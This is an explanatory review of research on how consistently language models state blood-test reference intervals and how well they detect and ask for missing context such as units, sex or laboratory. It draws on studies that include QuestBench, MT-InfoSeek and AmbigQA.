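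| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| **CV** | **50%** | **8%** |

The replies for bilirubin differ by at most 0.2 mg/dL at either limit, but the coefficient of variation (CV) is about six times as high for the lower limit because its mean is much smaller. Doctors rarely worry about low bilirubin, so the lower limit's 50% CV would hardly matter to a patient.

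Limits of zero cause an even bigger problem. If 99 out of 100 replies give a lower limit of 0 and the other gives 0.1, the CV is about 1,000%.

### How much the replies varied

After exclusions, the researchers had 246,842 intervals for 47 tests. The median CV was 26.5% for lower limits and 15.8% for upper limits. The middle half of the CVs ran from 7% to 129% for lower limits and from 4.5% to 45% for upper limits. Values near zero probably explain many of the highest CVs for lower limits, so the upper limits are a better guide to how much the intervals vary.

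A CV of 15.8% is large enough to change whether a result counts as normal. If a model's upper limit for ALT, a liver enzyme, averaged 40 U/L, the standard deviation would be about 6 U/L. A result of 42 could easily be normal by one reply's limit and high by the next. Real laboratories differ much less on some common tests. In the survey by Friedberg and colleagues, the middle 80% of lower limits for women's haemoglobin imply a CV of roughly 2%, though haemoglobin is easier to agree on than most tests.

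The newer models were more consistent. For upper limits, GPT-3.5 Turbo's median coefficient of variation was more than twice GPT-4's and nearly four times GPT-4o's. The patient's sex made no significant difference.

The CVs depended heavily on the test. The researchers sorted the tests by how well laboratories have harmonised them, using an international consortium's classification. CVs for tests without harmonisation were three times as high as those for well-harmonised tests for lower limits, and more than twice as high for upper limits. The limits for blood pH, which is well standardised, varied little, while those for the tumour markers free PSA and CA 19-9 varied a great deal. Many tumour markers have a lower limit at or near zero, which would inflate the CVs of their lower limits but can't explain the difference in upper limits.

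Meyer and colleagues suggest that the models had too little good training data on the poorly harmonised tests. Another possibility is that the models had plenty of data but the data were inconsistent. If different assays for CA 19-9 have different upper limits, a model trained on all of them might give one limit in one reply and another in the next. The variation would then fairly reflect how much laboratories differ. But someone who asks once sees only one interval, with no sign that the next reply might be different. This is one reason Meyer and colleagues want chatbots to refuse to interpret results that come without an interval.

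### The replies that dropped out

The analysis covers only about a third of the replies. Most of the rest dropped out because of their units. The researchers excluded a test if fewer than 80% of the repeated replies wrote the unit in the same way, and this removed 75 tests and 410,645 replies. (The counts are slightly off, since 75 and 47 make 122 tests and the number of requests implies 121.)

It is hard to tell how many of those 75 tests had a real disagreement about units, because the rule also caught spelling differences, such as "liter" and "litre", and mistakes, such as "pictogram" for "picogram". Some replies about haemoglobin attached Chinese words to the percent sign. These differences would not mislead a patient about a result in the way that confusing ng/mL with nmol/L would.

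Some unit errors were more serious, such as a reply that gave a haematocrit (the share of blood that consists of red cells) as 0.36 to 0.45 per cent instead of 36 to 45 per cent. In another study, *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction* (2024), GPT-4 supplied units and reference ranges for over 80 per cent of the variables in two hospital datasets, but some of the units differed from the ones the hospitals had used, and the researchers had to adjust ranges using medical literature.

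Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that excluding the tests with the messiest units may have made the models look more consistent than they were. Mixed units in the remaining tests could also have made the models look less consistent. The 80% rule removed whole tests, and Meyer and colleagues do not explain how they handled the occasional reply in a different unit within the tests that passed. Suppose 85 replies give a haemoglobin limit of 120 g/L and 15 give the same limit as 12 g/dL. If the analysis used the bare numbers, the CV would be 37% even though all the replies agreed.

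The researchers also discarded replies that broke the required format. This was much more common in the oldest model:

| Model | Replies that broke the format | Share of the model's 242,000 replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44,485 | 18.4% |
| GPT-4 | 11,581 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2,205 | 0.9% |

Some of these were untidy, but others were arguably the best replies in the study. One was the well-explained refusal to give a range for the enzyme ACE. In another, the model pointed out that PSA comes from the prostate and has no well-established range for women. A reply about total protein was less useful because the model asked for the man's diet and medical history, which a laboratory wouldn't normally use to decide which interval to print.

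The prompt forbade caveats, so the study can't show how often these models would have mentioned that intervals vary if a user had asked an ordinary question. GPT-4o's low rate of format errors means that it followed the instruction well, not that it was less able to give this warning.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A model that always gave 120–160 g/L for women's haemoglobin, without stating its assumptions, would have a CV of zero, the best possible score in this study. Its answer would still be wrong for a woman in Ontario whose laboratory uses 110–147. Meyer and colleagues did not compare the replies with correct intervals, and for many tests they couldn't have, because the correct interval depends on the laboratory and the assay, which the prompt left out. GPT-4o's lower CV could mean that its answers were closer to the typical intervals, or only that it was more likely to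 repeat the same answer.

*LabQAR*, a dataset from 2025, comes closer to testing accuracy. It contains 550 reference ranges for 363 tests, drawn from authoritative medical sources, with notes on sample type and factors such as age, sex and pregnancy. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models at predicting the ranges and classifying results as low, normal or high. Its performance shows some knowledge of published ranges, though not of any particular laboratory's.

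The variation also depends on a setting called temperature. A language model builds a reply by choosing among likely next words, and the temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. At zero, it should give almost the same reply every time. Meyer and colleagues do not report the temperature they used. If they kept OpenAI's default of 1, the models' replies could vary a lot.

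Jung, Kim and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Performance of Advanced Large Language Models in Laboratory Medicine*, set the temperature to zero and asked 12 models the same 320 multiple-choice questions three times. OpenAI's models chose the same option all three times for 95.0% of questions, Anthropic's for 98.7% and Google's for 99.5%. A lower temperature would probably have removed much of the variation in the intervals, but these figures don't show that it would have removed all of it, because one option out of five is easier to repeat than a pair of numbers. Lowering the temperature also wouldn't have given the models any more information about the laboratory.

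### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar test of reference intervals on newer models. GPT-4o, the newest of the three, came out in May 2024, so the CVs are weak evidence of what a user would get today.

The closest evidence comes from a late-2026 study of respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which compared 150 pairs of replies from each of three chatbots. The two replies were clinically consistent in 94.0% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% for Grok 4.1, and contradicted each other outright in one, three and five pairs respectively. The raters judged medical advice, so two replies could quote different normal ranges and still count as consistent if they led to the same advice.

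Some newer products may also ask clarifying questions before they answer. In July 2025, OpenEvidence (2025), a medical AI assistant, responded to a request for biomarker reference ranges by asking about the patient group and which region or laboratory standards to use. A single reply doesn't show how common this is, but the format of the study by Meyer and colleagues would not have allowed such questions.

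### Tests that supplied the interval, or rarely needed it

An earlier study for EFLM, the European federation of laboratory medicine, gave the model the reference intervals. *Potentials and pitfalls of ChatGPT and natural-language artificial intelligence models* (Cadamuro, Cabitza and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, on ten invented laboratory reports that listed the unit and interval for every result. ChatGPT only had to compare numbers to reach a verdict, and it generally did this well, although the raters noted failures in one case. Seven laboratory specialists gave its replies median scores of 5 for correctness, 6 for safety and 4 for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

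ChatGPT was much worse at judging how serious a result was. One patient had a haemoglobin of 77 g/L, against a reference interval of 128–168. ChatGPT treated this severe anaemia much like the same patient's abnormal blood fats and suggested that seeing a doctor would be a "good idea". Judging severity takes a decision limit, because a reference interval doesn't distinguish 77 from 127 when both are below it.

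The reports also left out whether the patient had fasted. A meal can raise glucose and triglycerides (a type of blood fat), but ChatGPT never mentioned this as a possible explanation. So a missing fact could change the interpretation even when every interval was supplied. Cadamuro and colleagues expected that real patients would probably leave the intervals out.

*Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2024) compares answers from five models with the top-rated human answers to 53 questions about laboratory results that people had posted on Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer site. When GPT-4 judged the answers, it rated its own as more correct than the human ones 98% of the time. A model is a poor judge of its own work, but medical experts agreed with GPT-4 on the seven questions they checked. Of their 35 ratings of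 GPT-4's accuracy, 32 were "high" or "very high".

The human answers were a weak baseline, and one expert called them "really bad answers." They averaged 90 words, compared with 333 for GPT-4, and some were a single sentence telling the person to see a doctor.

He and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could give a basic interpretation even when the question didn't include reference intervals. The choice of questions probably helped. Of the 53 questions, 18 mentioned triglycerides and 16 mentioned haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Doctors judge both mainly by widely shared decision limits, so the laboratory's own interval matters less. Only one question mentioned vitamin D. The researchers also selected only clear questions, which may have excluded some that lacked important facts.

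They still found that the models didn't ask clarifying questions when important information was missing. For some tests, the answer could have depended on the person's age, sex or pregnancy status.

### Exam results

Newer models do very well on laboratory medicine exams. In *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, Murakami, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2026) gave six models 800 questions from the exam that laboratory technicians take in Japan. GPT-5 scored 93.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.5%, while human candidates averaged 69.7%. The models did about as well on 200 questions from 2025, which they could not have seen in training.

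GPT-4o, one of the models in the study of reference intervals, scored 81.7% on the laboratory medicine exam, higher than the average candidate. But general knowledge of laboratory medicine doesn't include which laboratory a particular patient used. An exam question normally includes the facts needed to answer it, and at least one of the listed options must be right. Murakami and colleagues also told the models to reply with only the option numbers. A model could therefore get full marks without having to identify a missing fact.

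Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, used longer textbook cases that gave the patient's history, examination and first test results. ChatGPT-5.2 answered 96% of 500 multiple-choice questions correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 95% and DeepSeek-V3.2 94%. These scores, too, come from prompts that already included the patient's relevant details.

Exams sometimes leave context unstated. Jung and colleagues took their 320 questions from exams for Korean doctors training in laboratory medicine. The 12 models averaged 38.8% on blood transfusion and between 65% and 74% on each of the other five subjects. For the three newest models, the researchers attributed more than half of the transfusion errors to a poor understanding of the regional context. Transfusion rules vary by country, and a trainee in Korea would know without being told that the questions were about Korean practice.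 Human candidates did not do noticeably worse on transfusion than on other subjects. The models may have failed to infer the country from the Korean text, or inferred it but applied the wrong rules.

Removing a fact from the prompt measures more directly how much a model relies on it. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (2026) tested the models on 100 real blood counts with their reference intervals, the patients' symptoms and the doctor's initial suspicion, then repeated the test without the suspicion. The share of cases in which the model's first diagnosis was correct fell from 93% to 79% for GPT-5, from 92% to 77% for DeepSeek R1 and from 89% to 72% for Grok 4. A doctor's suspicion is often close to the final diagnosis, so leaving out a more ordinary fact would probably reduce accuracy less. The prompt banned disclaimers, so the models could not warn that a diagnosis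 was less certain without the doctor's suspicion.

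## Whether models notice that a fact is missing

A model that doesn't notice a missing fact can't ask for it, look it up or warn the user about it. To test whether models notice, researchers need questions for which they know exactly what is missing. They seldom know this about real patients' questions, so most of the evidence comes from puzzles and quiz questions.

### A missing fact as a constraint problem

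Li and colleagues, who built the QuestBench test, treat a question as a constraint satisfaction problem, the format computer scientists use for puzzles like sudoku. It has five parts:

- the variables, meaning all the quantities that bear on the answer
- a domain for each variable, meaning the values it could take
- the constraints, meaning the rules that connect the variables
- the known values, which the person asking has supplied
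- the target, meaning the variable the person wants to know

A question has a single answer if the target comes out the same under every way of filling in the unknown variables that obeys the constraints. Otherwise, the question is underspecified. A set of variables is "sufficient" if learning their values would settle the target, whatever those values turned out to be. A model should ask about the smallest sufficient set, whose size Huang, Zhang and colleagues call k.

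For "My vitamin D is 25, is that low?", the variables are the number, the unit and the verdict. By the NIH thresholds, a level is low if it is under 20 ng/mL (50 nmol/L). Two combinations are therefore possible, 25 ng/mL with "adequate" and 25 nmol/L with "low". Knowing the unit would be enough to determine the verdict, so k is 1. If the number were 8, the verdict would be "low" in either unit, so k would be 0.

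Whether a testosterone result is normal can depend on the person's sex and the unit of measurement, and someone who asks only "My testosterone is 20, is that normal?" gives neither. Typical intervals for adults are roughly 9 to 32 nmol/L for men and 0.5 to 2.4 nmol/L for women. The usual unit in the United States is nanograms per decilitre (ng/dL), and 1 nmol/L is about 29 ng/dL.

| Unit | Person | Is 20 normal? |
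| --- | --- | --- |
| nmol/L | Adult man | Yes |
| nmol/L | Boy before puberty | No, far too high |
| nmol/L | Woman | No, far too high |
| ng/dL | Adult man | No, far too low |
| ng/dL | Boy before puberty | Borderline, so it depends on the assay |
| ng/dL | Woman | Probably, but it is near the lower limit, so it depends on the assay |

In the worst case the model needs the unit, the sex, the age and the assay, so k is 4. But if the person is a woman whose laboratory reports in nmol/L, two facts are enough. Huang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a guessing game about an animal that can swim, which might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Learning that it has gills is enough to identify the shark, but identifying the penguin takes three questions. A model therefore can't fix the number of questions in advance and has to check after each reply whether it knows enough to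 answer.

The size of the smallest set, k, also depends on what the model can ask about. The reference interval printed on the laboratory report already reflects the laboratory's assay and unit, and usually the patient's sex and age. If the user can read out the interval, it replaces all four facts and k falls to 1, provided the laboratory chose the interval for the right group.

This account assumes the constraints are given, but someone who asks about testosterone doesn't explain that the reference interval depends on sex. The model has to supply that rule from its training, and if it learned the rule incorrectly, it will misidentify what is missing.

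### One missing fact

Every incomplete problem in QuestBench lacks exactly one fact. The logic puzzles give rules about an imaginary person ("If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn") and ask whether she has another trait. The planning puzzles ask for the shortest way to rearrange a stack of blocks whose starting position is only partly known. The maths problems are school exercises with one number removed, written in words or as equations. The model is given a list of questions and picks the one that would supply the missing fact.

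Li and colleagues ran the test between June 2024 and March 2025. These are the scores of four of the stronger models, without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step:

| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths in words | Maths as equations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 50% | 42% | 91% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 47% | 85% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 8% | 91% | 95% |
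| GPT-4o | 27% | 24% | 87% | 97% |

The maths problems have three or four variables on average, the logic puzzles 38 and the planning puzzles 46. A question about a blood test is closer to the maths problems, since only a few facts could affect the answer. That is mildly encouraging, though a patient's question, unlike the equations, doesn't include the rules for answering it.

Models scored low on the logic puzzles even when they could do the logic. When Li and colleagues kept only the puzzles that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, no model's score on choosing the question rose by more than about one percentage point. A conventional search program that looked ten steps deep chose correctly in 99.8% of the logic puzzles. So the models could apply the rules, but often couldn't work backwards from the target to the missing fact.

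In another test, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to reply "not sure" when a fact was missing. In the planning set, 41.8% of the problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o replied "not sure" to 0.7% of the set, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%. Telling the models to reason step by step helped some of them with the equations. It raised Claude's score from 65 to 97 out of 100 but lowered Gemini's from 22 to 12. The score penalises both missed gaps and false alarms.

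Models that were better at noticing that information was missing were only slightly better at identifying it. The correlation between the two abilities ranged from 0.09 for the logic puzzles to 0.29 for the equations. So a reply like "I'd need more information to interpret this" is weak evidence that the model could name the missing information.

### Several missing facts

In August 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to problems that lack up to four facts. Their test suite, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems drawn from logic puzzles, equations, gene networks, clinical guidelines and the game of 20 questions. The model asks for one fact at a time and, after each reply, either asks for another or gives its final answer.

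Their main measure is "final sufficiency", the share of runs in which the facts the model gathered were enough to determine the answer. This gives no credit for lucky guesses. In the logic puzzles, sufficiency fell for every model as more facts went missing, but by very different amounts:

| Model | 1 missing | 2 missing | 3 missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 91% | 86% |
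| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 60% | 41% |
| Qwen3-30B (an open model) | 71% | 49% | 28% |

With three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash still answered 67.5% of the yes-or-no puzzles correctly. A model that was right whenever it had enough facts and guessed at random otherwise would score about 70%, so the correct answers Gemini gave without enough facts look like luck.

Gemini 3 Flash asked an average of only 2.8 questions in these puzzles, and some of them were not useful. GPT-5 averaged 4.7, and in about four runs out of five it kept asking after it had enough information.

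Performance also depended on the field. GPT-5 mini gathered enough facts in every problem of the harder equation set, even when four were missing. In one of the gene-network tasks, GPT-5 fell from 96% with one missing fact to 63% with four. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% on the same task with four missing, but only 38% on the logic puzzles with three. A model's score on logic puzzles is therefore weak evidence of whether it would ask a patient for the right facts.

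The clinical problems are the closest to a patient's question. The researchers took 59 diagnostic pathways from textbooks and guidelines and removed the last one to four findings. When every question it could ask was relevant, GPT-5 reached the right recommendation in 79% of cases with one finding missing and 70% with four missing. Gemini 3 Flash reached it in 87% and 79%. Models were also less accurate when they asked questions in the wrong order, even if they eventually collected every finding. For pelvic pain, for instance, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic.

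Huang, Zhang and colleagues also asked models how many facts a logic puzzle lacked. The models answered "none" only 0.6% of the time, so they could tell that something was missing. But GPT-5 gave the right number for 94% of puzzles that lacked one fact, 50% of those that lacked two and 26% of those that lacked three. When the true number was two, models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. A model that undercounts like this might ask for the unit of a testosterone result but interpret the result without asking the patient's sex.

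Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. When two facts were missing, Gemini 3 Flash chose exactly the right pair in 22% of puzzles without being told the number and in 35% when told.

Some failures occurred because the model stopped asking questions too early. In one experiment with three missing facts, the researchers rejected any answer that a model gave before it had asked three questions. Sufficiency rose from 28% to 53% for Qwen3-30B, which could evidently find more of the facts than it normally did. The change made little difference to GPT-5 mini, which rarely stopped too early anyway.

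If a model's first round of written reasoning on a logic puzzle named the specific facts that mattered, the model was more likely to end up with enough of them. General remarks, such as "I need more information", had almost no relation to success.

These results may overstate the weaker models' ability. The prompts for the logic and gene problems warned that the initial facts were insufficient, which users don't normally do when they leave something out. Without the warning, a small Qwen model's sufficiency in the logic puzzles dropped by 14 percentage points, while GPT-5 mini's hardly changed.

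### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared what models conclude about a question with what they do when asked to answer it. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries that annotators had checked for multiple answers. Of these, 425 were clear and 575 were ambiguous, in a broad sense that includes missing context, such as the year in "Who was the president?"

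Ten models answered each question, both with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. In a separate run, the same models judged whether each question was ambiguous. Finally, another model, GPT-5 nano, sorted the answers from the first run by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. A reply could contain more than one of these. The results without retrieved passages were:

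| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Answered ambiguous questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 92.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 98.3% |
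| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 85.7% |

Most models classified the majority of ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but on average they asked for clarification on only 1% of them. Seven of the ten answered more than 95% of the time, and refusals were even rarer than clarifying questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect more ambiguity than their responses show, and suspect that training rewards direct answers.

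The "knowing" half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because most models also judged a large share of the clear questions to be ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called clear and ambiguous questions ambiguous about equally often, so its judgements were almost no help in telling them apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did best, calling ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more than any other model, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than ambiguous ones.

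Models asked clarifying questions even less often when they were given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and no model's rate rose. But the passages raised average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. This trade-off matters for blood tests because a web search for the normal haemoglobin range will turn up some laboratory's interval, and a model that has found one may be less likely to ask which laboratory the patient used.

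The 1% figure may not apply to today's chatbots, because the models date from 2023 to 2025 and the task prompt asked for an answer, which discourages questions. The sorting scheme also had no category for stated assumptions or case-by-case answers, so a reply that gave one answer for each possible year would have counted as a plain answer, though it handles the missing year well. The study shows that these models rarely asked for the missing fact, but not how often they assumed it without saying so.

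### Missing context in benchmarks

If models usually answer anyway, they should give more wrong answers on ordinary benchmarks when context is missing. In February 2026, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle found this pattern in all four benchmarks they examined. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored significantly lower on the questions that the researchers' classifier had marked as underspecified.

Their broad definition of "underspecified" includes questions with missing facts or ambiguous names, as well as questions that leave the level of detail open or depend on an unstated standard, such as what makes a smartwatch "best".

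When the researchers had one model rewrite the marked questions and the other answer them, scores rose in every case but one:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |

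Some of the gain may come from repairing bad questions. One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the "Wedding March", also known as "Here Comes the Bride". Gemini answered Wagner, who wrote "Here Comes the Bride", but the benchmark's expected answer was Mendelssohn, who wrote a different wedding march. The rewriter had access to the expected answers, so it could change a question to fit its answer.

The classifier also seems to have confused difficult facts with missing context. It marked as underspecified a FRAMES question about the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811, because historians dispute the cause of death. The question isn't missing any context, since the composer is plainly Liszt. FRAMES consists of such multi-step questions, so the classifier's estimate that 53% of them are underspecified is probably too high.

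### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to detect a missing fact is to ask a model whether the question lacks one. This takes one extra request, but the result depends heavily on the model. With the same prompt, GPT-4 classified 15% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions as ambiguous, while GPT-4o classified 80% that way. Larger models aren't necessarily better. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle compared ten open models as classifiers, and the best was one of the smallest, with 4 billion parameters. It matched the labels on 71% of the 855 questions in their main set.

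Detecting a missing fact is difficult partly because "Is anything missing?" has no clear answer. Annotators disagree about it too, and Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle excluded AmbigQA's labels from their main set because they found the labels inconsistent. Every question omits something, so a useful detector has to pick out the omissions that would change the answer. The other methods try to do this by looking at the answers themselves.

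### Sampling several answers

A system can put the same question to a model several times, group the replies that mean the same thing and measure how evenly they spread across the groups. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. The entropy is 0 bits if all replies agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings.

Suppose a system samples ten answers to whether a vitamin D level of 25 is low, and all ten amount to "no". The entropy is zero, so the system flags no problem. But the model may have answered as if the unit were ng/mL every time. The method can't detect when every reply relies on the same unstated default, and this is the most worrying case because the user also sees a confident answer.

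Sampling can also wrongly flag a complete question as missing a fact, because a model's guesses may vary when it lacks the answer. How often sampling flags a question also depends on the model. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, GPT-4o's replies varied less than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so sampling would flag fewer of GPT-4o's, although neither model had been told which laboratory had done the test.

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, measured how well sampling detects ambiguous AmbigQA questions. Sampling scored between 49 and 50 out of 100, no better than guessing. A mixture of different models did no better than samples from Google's small, open Gemma models. Sampling scored 73 to 78 on another dataset, which pairs intact questions with damaged versions. It may work when the damage leaves a model with no obvious default,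 though the researchers did not test this explanation.

### Varying the supposed context

A system can fill in the missing fact in different ways and check whether the answer changes, instead of repeating the question unchanged. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes an early version of this method, in which GPT-4 writes the possible clarifications.

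For the vitamin D question, the system would ask ten times with "suppose the unit is ng/mL" and ten times with "suppose the unit is nmol/L". These invented results show three possible outcomes:

| Case | "Is it low?", no unit given | Suppose ng/mL | Suppose nmol/L | Entropy due to the unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result of 25, model knows both sets of thresholds | 10 no | 9 no, 1 yes | 1 no, 9 yes | 0.53 bits |
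| Result of 8, same model | 10 yes | 10 yes | 10 yes | 0 bits |
| Result of 25, model knows only the ng/mL thresholds | 10 no | 10 no | 10 no | 0 bits |

The last column is the entropy of the pooled replies minus the average entropy within each unit. In the top row, the 20 pooled replies split evenly, which gives 1 bit. Within each unit, the replies split nine to one, which gives 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the uncertainty that learning the unit would remove. The system detects a default that plain sampling missed, and it correctly does not flag the result of 8.

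The remaining 0.47 bits need a different response. Earlier work attributed them to gaps in the model's knowledge, but Vashurin and colleagues point out that some may be real uncertainty that even a perfect model would have. They separate the two by comparing several models. With vitamin D, part of the remainder would come from experts' doubts about the thresholds, which another question to the user wouldn't resolve.

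Varying the context raised the AmbigQA scores to between 60 and 67. This is better than guessing, but a detector this weak would still miss many gaps or raise many false alarms. On the damaged questions, varying the context scored 77 to 79, only slightly better than sampling.

The method can fail even for a model that knows both sets of thresholds, because it tests only the facts that the system varies. If those include the patient's age and the season but not the unit, the verdict on 25 won't change. The result also depends on how likely the system assumes each context is. If it assumes that 90% of users have results in ng/mL and weights the replies accordingly, the entropy due to the unit falls from 0.53 to 0.21 bits. That might be too low to trigger a question, although one user in ten would get the wrong verdict.

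The bottom row of the table is the failure that Nahum and colleagues warned about, and it is harder to fix. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gap between the ambiguity in the world and the ambiguity a given model can detect. The paper's example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films. A model that has information about only the 2016 film can't detect this ambiguity. In the paper's tests, larger models found more of the possible answers, but even the strongest found far fewer than exist.

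Tang and colleagues propose having the model list every answer it considers plausible, write a more specific question to fit each one, and then answer those questions from scratch. An answer counts only if the model reliably gives it again. For a vitamin D level of 25, the answer "low" should lead to a question that specifies nmol/L, and the model should answer that question with "low". If two different answers pass this check, the model should probably ask for the missing context. The check filters out alternatives that the model made up, but it can't add one that the model doesn't know.

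Tang and colleagues argue that how a model should respond depends on which answers it has learned. That is a reasonable description of what a model can do by itself, but it doesn't help a patient whose result is in nmol/L when the chatbot has learned only the ng/mL thresholds. Catching that error requires information from outside the model. For common blood tests, this could be as simple as a table, written by laboratory specialists, of the units, patient groups and assays that change how each result should be interpreted. A program could check every question against the table before the model answers, and a vitamin D result of "25" with no unit would fail the check regardless of the model's confidence.

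## Getting the missing fact from documents, records or the user

When a user writes "My vitamin D is 25" without a unit, it makes sense for the model to look first in any uploaded reports, linked health records and earlier messages, which may already give the unit. The model can also ask, but a question takes the user's time and may go unanswered.

### The laboratory report

For most blood tests, the best source for the reference range is the interval printed next to the result, with its unit, because it reflects the laboratory's own assay. If a woman has a haemoglobin of 115 g/L and her report gives a range of 110–147, the model can tell her that the result is within her laboratory's normal range without knowing which laboratory it was.

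However, the printed interval may be for the wrong group of people. *Lab-AI* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the websites where patients read their results usually show one range per test, regardless of factors such as age and sex. That can't be true everywhere, since the Ontario reports had separate intervals for women, but it is a reason to check that the interval fits the patient, for example when the patient is pregnant.

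The interval may also be unsuited to the user's question. A laboratory that prints 30–100 ng/mL for vitamin D would mark 25 as low, although NIH considers 20 or above adequate for most people. A model that only compared 25 with the printed range would tell the user they were short of vitamin D. It would do better to report both the laboratory's range and NIH's threshold and explain why they differ.

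An uploaded report adds facts that the user might not think to type, such as the patient's age and sex, the date, the laboratory's name and sometimes earlier results. It can also lead to mistakes. A photograph can cut off the column of units, or the model can take last year's result for this year's. Many European countries write decimals with a comma, so a model could read a potassium of "4,5" as 45. The patient may also be the user's parent or child rather than the user. A simple safeguard is for the model to repeat what it has read ("haemoglobin 115 g/L, range 110–147") before it interprets the result, so the user can correct it.

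### Health records, earlier messages and location

A linked health record can supply the patient's age, sex, medicines, diagnoses and past results. *Polaris* (2024) describes an early health assistant made up of several language models. Its component for laboratory results adjusts normal ranges for age, gender and medication, checks whether a reported value is plausible, and handles requests such as "Do all my lab results look normal?" With past results, an assistant could also notice that a woman's haemoglobin had fallen from 145 to 122 g/L, even though both values are inside the printed range.

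Records can be out of date or incomplete, though. A medication list may include a drug the patient stopped taking a year ago and omit their over-the-counter biotin, which can distort some hormone tests. Records also mix results from different laboratories. If one laboratory reported a vitamin D level of 62 nmol/L and another later reported 25 ng/mL, the level has barely changed, but a model that ignored the units would calculate a 60% fall. New equipment can also make a stable level appear to change, even when the unit stays the same. In CLSI's example of a switch between two instruments, a patient's result would rise from 100 to about 156 although their true level had not changed.

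As of December 2026, there seems to be little published evidence on how often assistants linked to health records make such mistakes.

Earlier messages may contain the missing fact, such as the user's sex, a pregnancy or the unit on their last test report. The main danger in relying on them is that people also ask on behalf of others. Suppose an assistant remembers that the user is a 34-year-old woman, and she asks whether a haemoglobin of 125 g/L is low without mentioning that the result is her father's. By WHO's cutoffs, 125 is normal for her but indicates anaemia in him. Stored facts also go out of date, as when a pregnancy ends.

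Location makes some units more likely than others. American laboratories mostly report vitamin D in ng/mL and British ones in nmol/L, so a model that knows the user is in Manchester has good reason to suspect that a result of 25 is low. Location can also indicate the altitude, which WHO's haemoglobin cutoffs depend on, and it determines the answer to many questions about law or tax. But the user's location isn't always the one that matters. The unit depends on where the laboratory is, and a British student who asks about the drinking age before a trip to Chicago needs the American one.

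### Looking up the range

If the model has the name of the laboratory that did the test, it may be able to find that laboratory's handbook, such as the online test directory of ARUP Laboratories in the United States. The handbook can give the assay, the unit and separate reference intervals by age and sex, including intervals that didn't fit on the patient's report. It normally describes current practice, so it can be wrong for an older result if the laboratory has since changed its equipment.

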